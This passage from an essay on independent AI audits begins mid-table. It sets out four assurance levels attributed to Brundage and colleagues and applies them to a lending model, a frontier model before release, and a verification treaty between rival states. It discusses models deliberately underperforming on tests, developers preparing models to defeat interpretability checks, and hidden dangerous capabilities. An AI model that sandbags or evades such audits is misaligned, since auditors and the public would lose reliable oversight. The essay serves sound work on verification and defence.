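| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Queries to several versions; the company's own statements about training | Can't detect intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some internals; samples of training logs and data | May catch cherry-picked results, but assumes no active deception | About $1 million or more | Expected by mid-2026 with investment |
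| 3, high | Several years | Full access to weights and activations; training data; proof of training | Should catch most concealment, but not the most sophisticated | Several million dollars a year | Very difficult |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Aims to detect active deception by a well-funded developer | Several million dollars a year | Infeasible |

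Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates are rough. The estimate for level 4 is especially uncertain because nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all of the most advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At level 2, they gather most of the evidence themselves and can use a model's internals to investigate whether it is underperforming on tests. Only level 3 includes comprehensive interpretability research, along with proof of training.

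This is a sensible combination, because interpretability evidence needs some protection against manipulation before it can clear a suspected developer. It also means the audits recommended for the near future can't fully provide that protection. If a level 2 auditor searched a model's activations for signs of deliberate underperformance and found none, the result would be useful to a reader worried about accidents, but much less informative to one who suspected the company of preparing the model for the search.

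Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical reader, who expects the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat, shouldn't rely even on level 3 when the stakes are very high. The main difficulty is that auditors can examine everything they receive and still not know what the company left out. Level 4 would therefore add several independently selected teams, rewards for whistleblowers and destructive tests on samples of hardware.

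A practical weakness of the levels is that they bundle cheap protections with expensive ones. An auditor at level 1 can't verify a company's training run, but could still record a fingerprint and keep the test questions secret. Postponing these precautions until someone pays for a level 3 audit would be a mistake.

The proposal also comes from people with a stake in the growth of auditing. Brundage co-founded AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes the proposal. AVERI describes itself as a think tank and doesn't plan to become a large auditing firm. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), and one of its funders is the AI Underwriting Company. No single donor supplies most of its money, but companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have offered it free use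 of their models, as Brundage discloses in *The Launch of AVERI*.

### A lender's scoring model

Brundage and colleagues designed their levels for the most advanced AI companies, and the prices don't fit the loan example well. A small lender might be unable to afford even a level 1 audit at $300,000. But much of what makes level 3 difficult becomes easy when the model is small enough for the auditor to retrain.

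The auditor should assume that the company might be deceptive, since rejected applicants can't check anything themselves and guarding against deception takes little effort. The most likely deception is choosing a convenient model from many, because this involves no forged evidence. Before training begins, the company should therefore register how it will choose a model.

Chou and colleagues doubt that pre-registration suits products that companies update constantly, since even the model's goal may change. They recommend that companies keep dated copies of every version instead. If an applicant challenges a refusal from March, the auditor can then examine the model that made the decision, and the company can't substitute a new one that gives a better answer. A lender that replaces its model once a year could both pre-register and keep dated copies.

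An auditor doesn't have to assume throughout the audit that the developer is adversarial. The developer's motives matter when the auditor finds nothing, but they hardly matter when the auditor finds, for example, that a lending model learned from years of biased decisions by loan officers.

### A frontier model before release

An evaluator may have only a few weeks to audit a frontier model before its release. That is enough time for a level 1 audit but not for repeating the training run, and the company may not allow access to the weights.

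The auditor should at least assume that the developer is under pressure. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies may push their safety teams to narrow an investigation or approve a model early to meet a release date. The auditor can ask which tests and tools guided the final repairs to the model, then rely on different ones. This takes little effort and doesn't require accusing anyone of lying.

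With the access available, the auditor can't rule out a deceptive developer, and should state this beside the report's main finding. "We found no hidden objective, assuming that the company did not prepare the model for our tools" is weaker but more accurate than "We found no hidden objective". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, if the company refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise a company could get a better report by refusing access that would reveal a problem.

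For some decisions, such a qualified finding won't be enough. For example, a government may need to know that a developer hasn't hidden a model's ability to help someone kill thousands of people. A level 1 audit can't provide that assurance, however carefully the auditor words the finding. The government would then have to restrict the release, wait for better evidence or knowingly accept the risk. Assuming that the developer is honest just because no better audit is available would hide the need to make that choice.

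### A treaty between rival states

Suppose two rival states agree not to train models for certain kinds of cyberattack. Each expects the other to cheat if it can, and each has expert researchers, secret computing centres and the power to order companies to stay silent. With an audit below level 4, neither state could be confident that the other was complying. Brundage and colleagues suggest that level 4 may be necessary for agreements between the United States and China, but audits at that level are not yet possible.

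Inspectors from a rival state might want to invent a fault and steal the weights, whereas an auditor of the loan model gains nothing by doing either. The host would therefore insist that the inspectors take away as little information as possible, while the inspectors would want to use tools that the host hadn't seen. Sealed hardware could protect both sides' secrets only if both sides trusted the chips, so level 4 includes taking some of the chips apart.

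Interpretability would be a poor foundation for such a treaty. A state could spend years preparing the model it declares, and inspectors who found nothing wrong with that model would learn nothing about a second one elsewhere. A limit on large training runs would be easier to check, because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could still use interpretability tools to look for violations in the declared models, since any finding they could confirm through a model's behaviour would count against the state, whatever its intentions.
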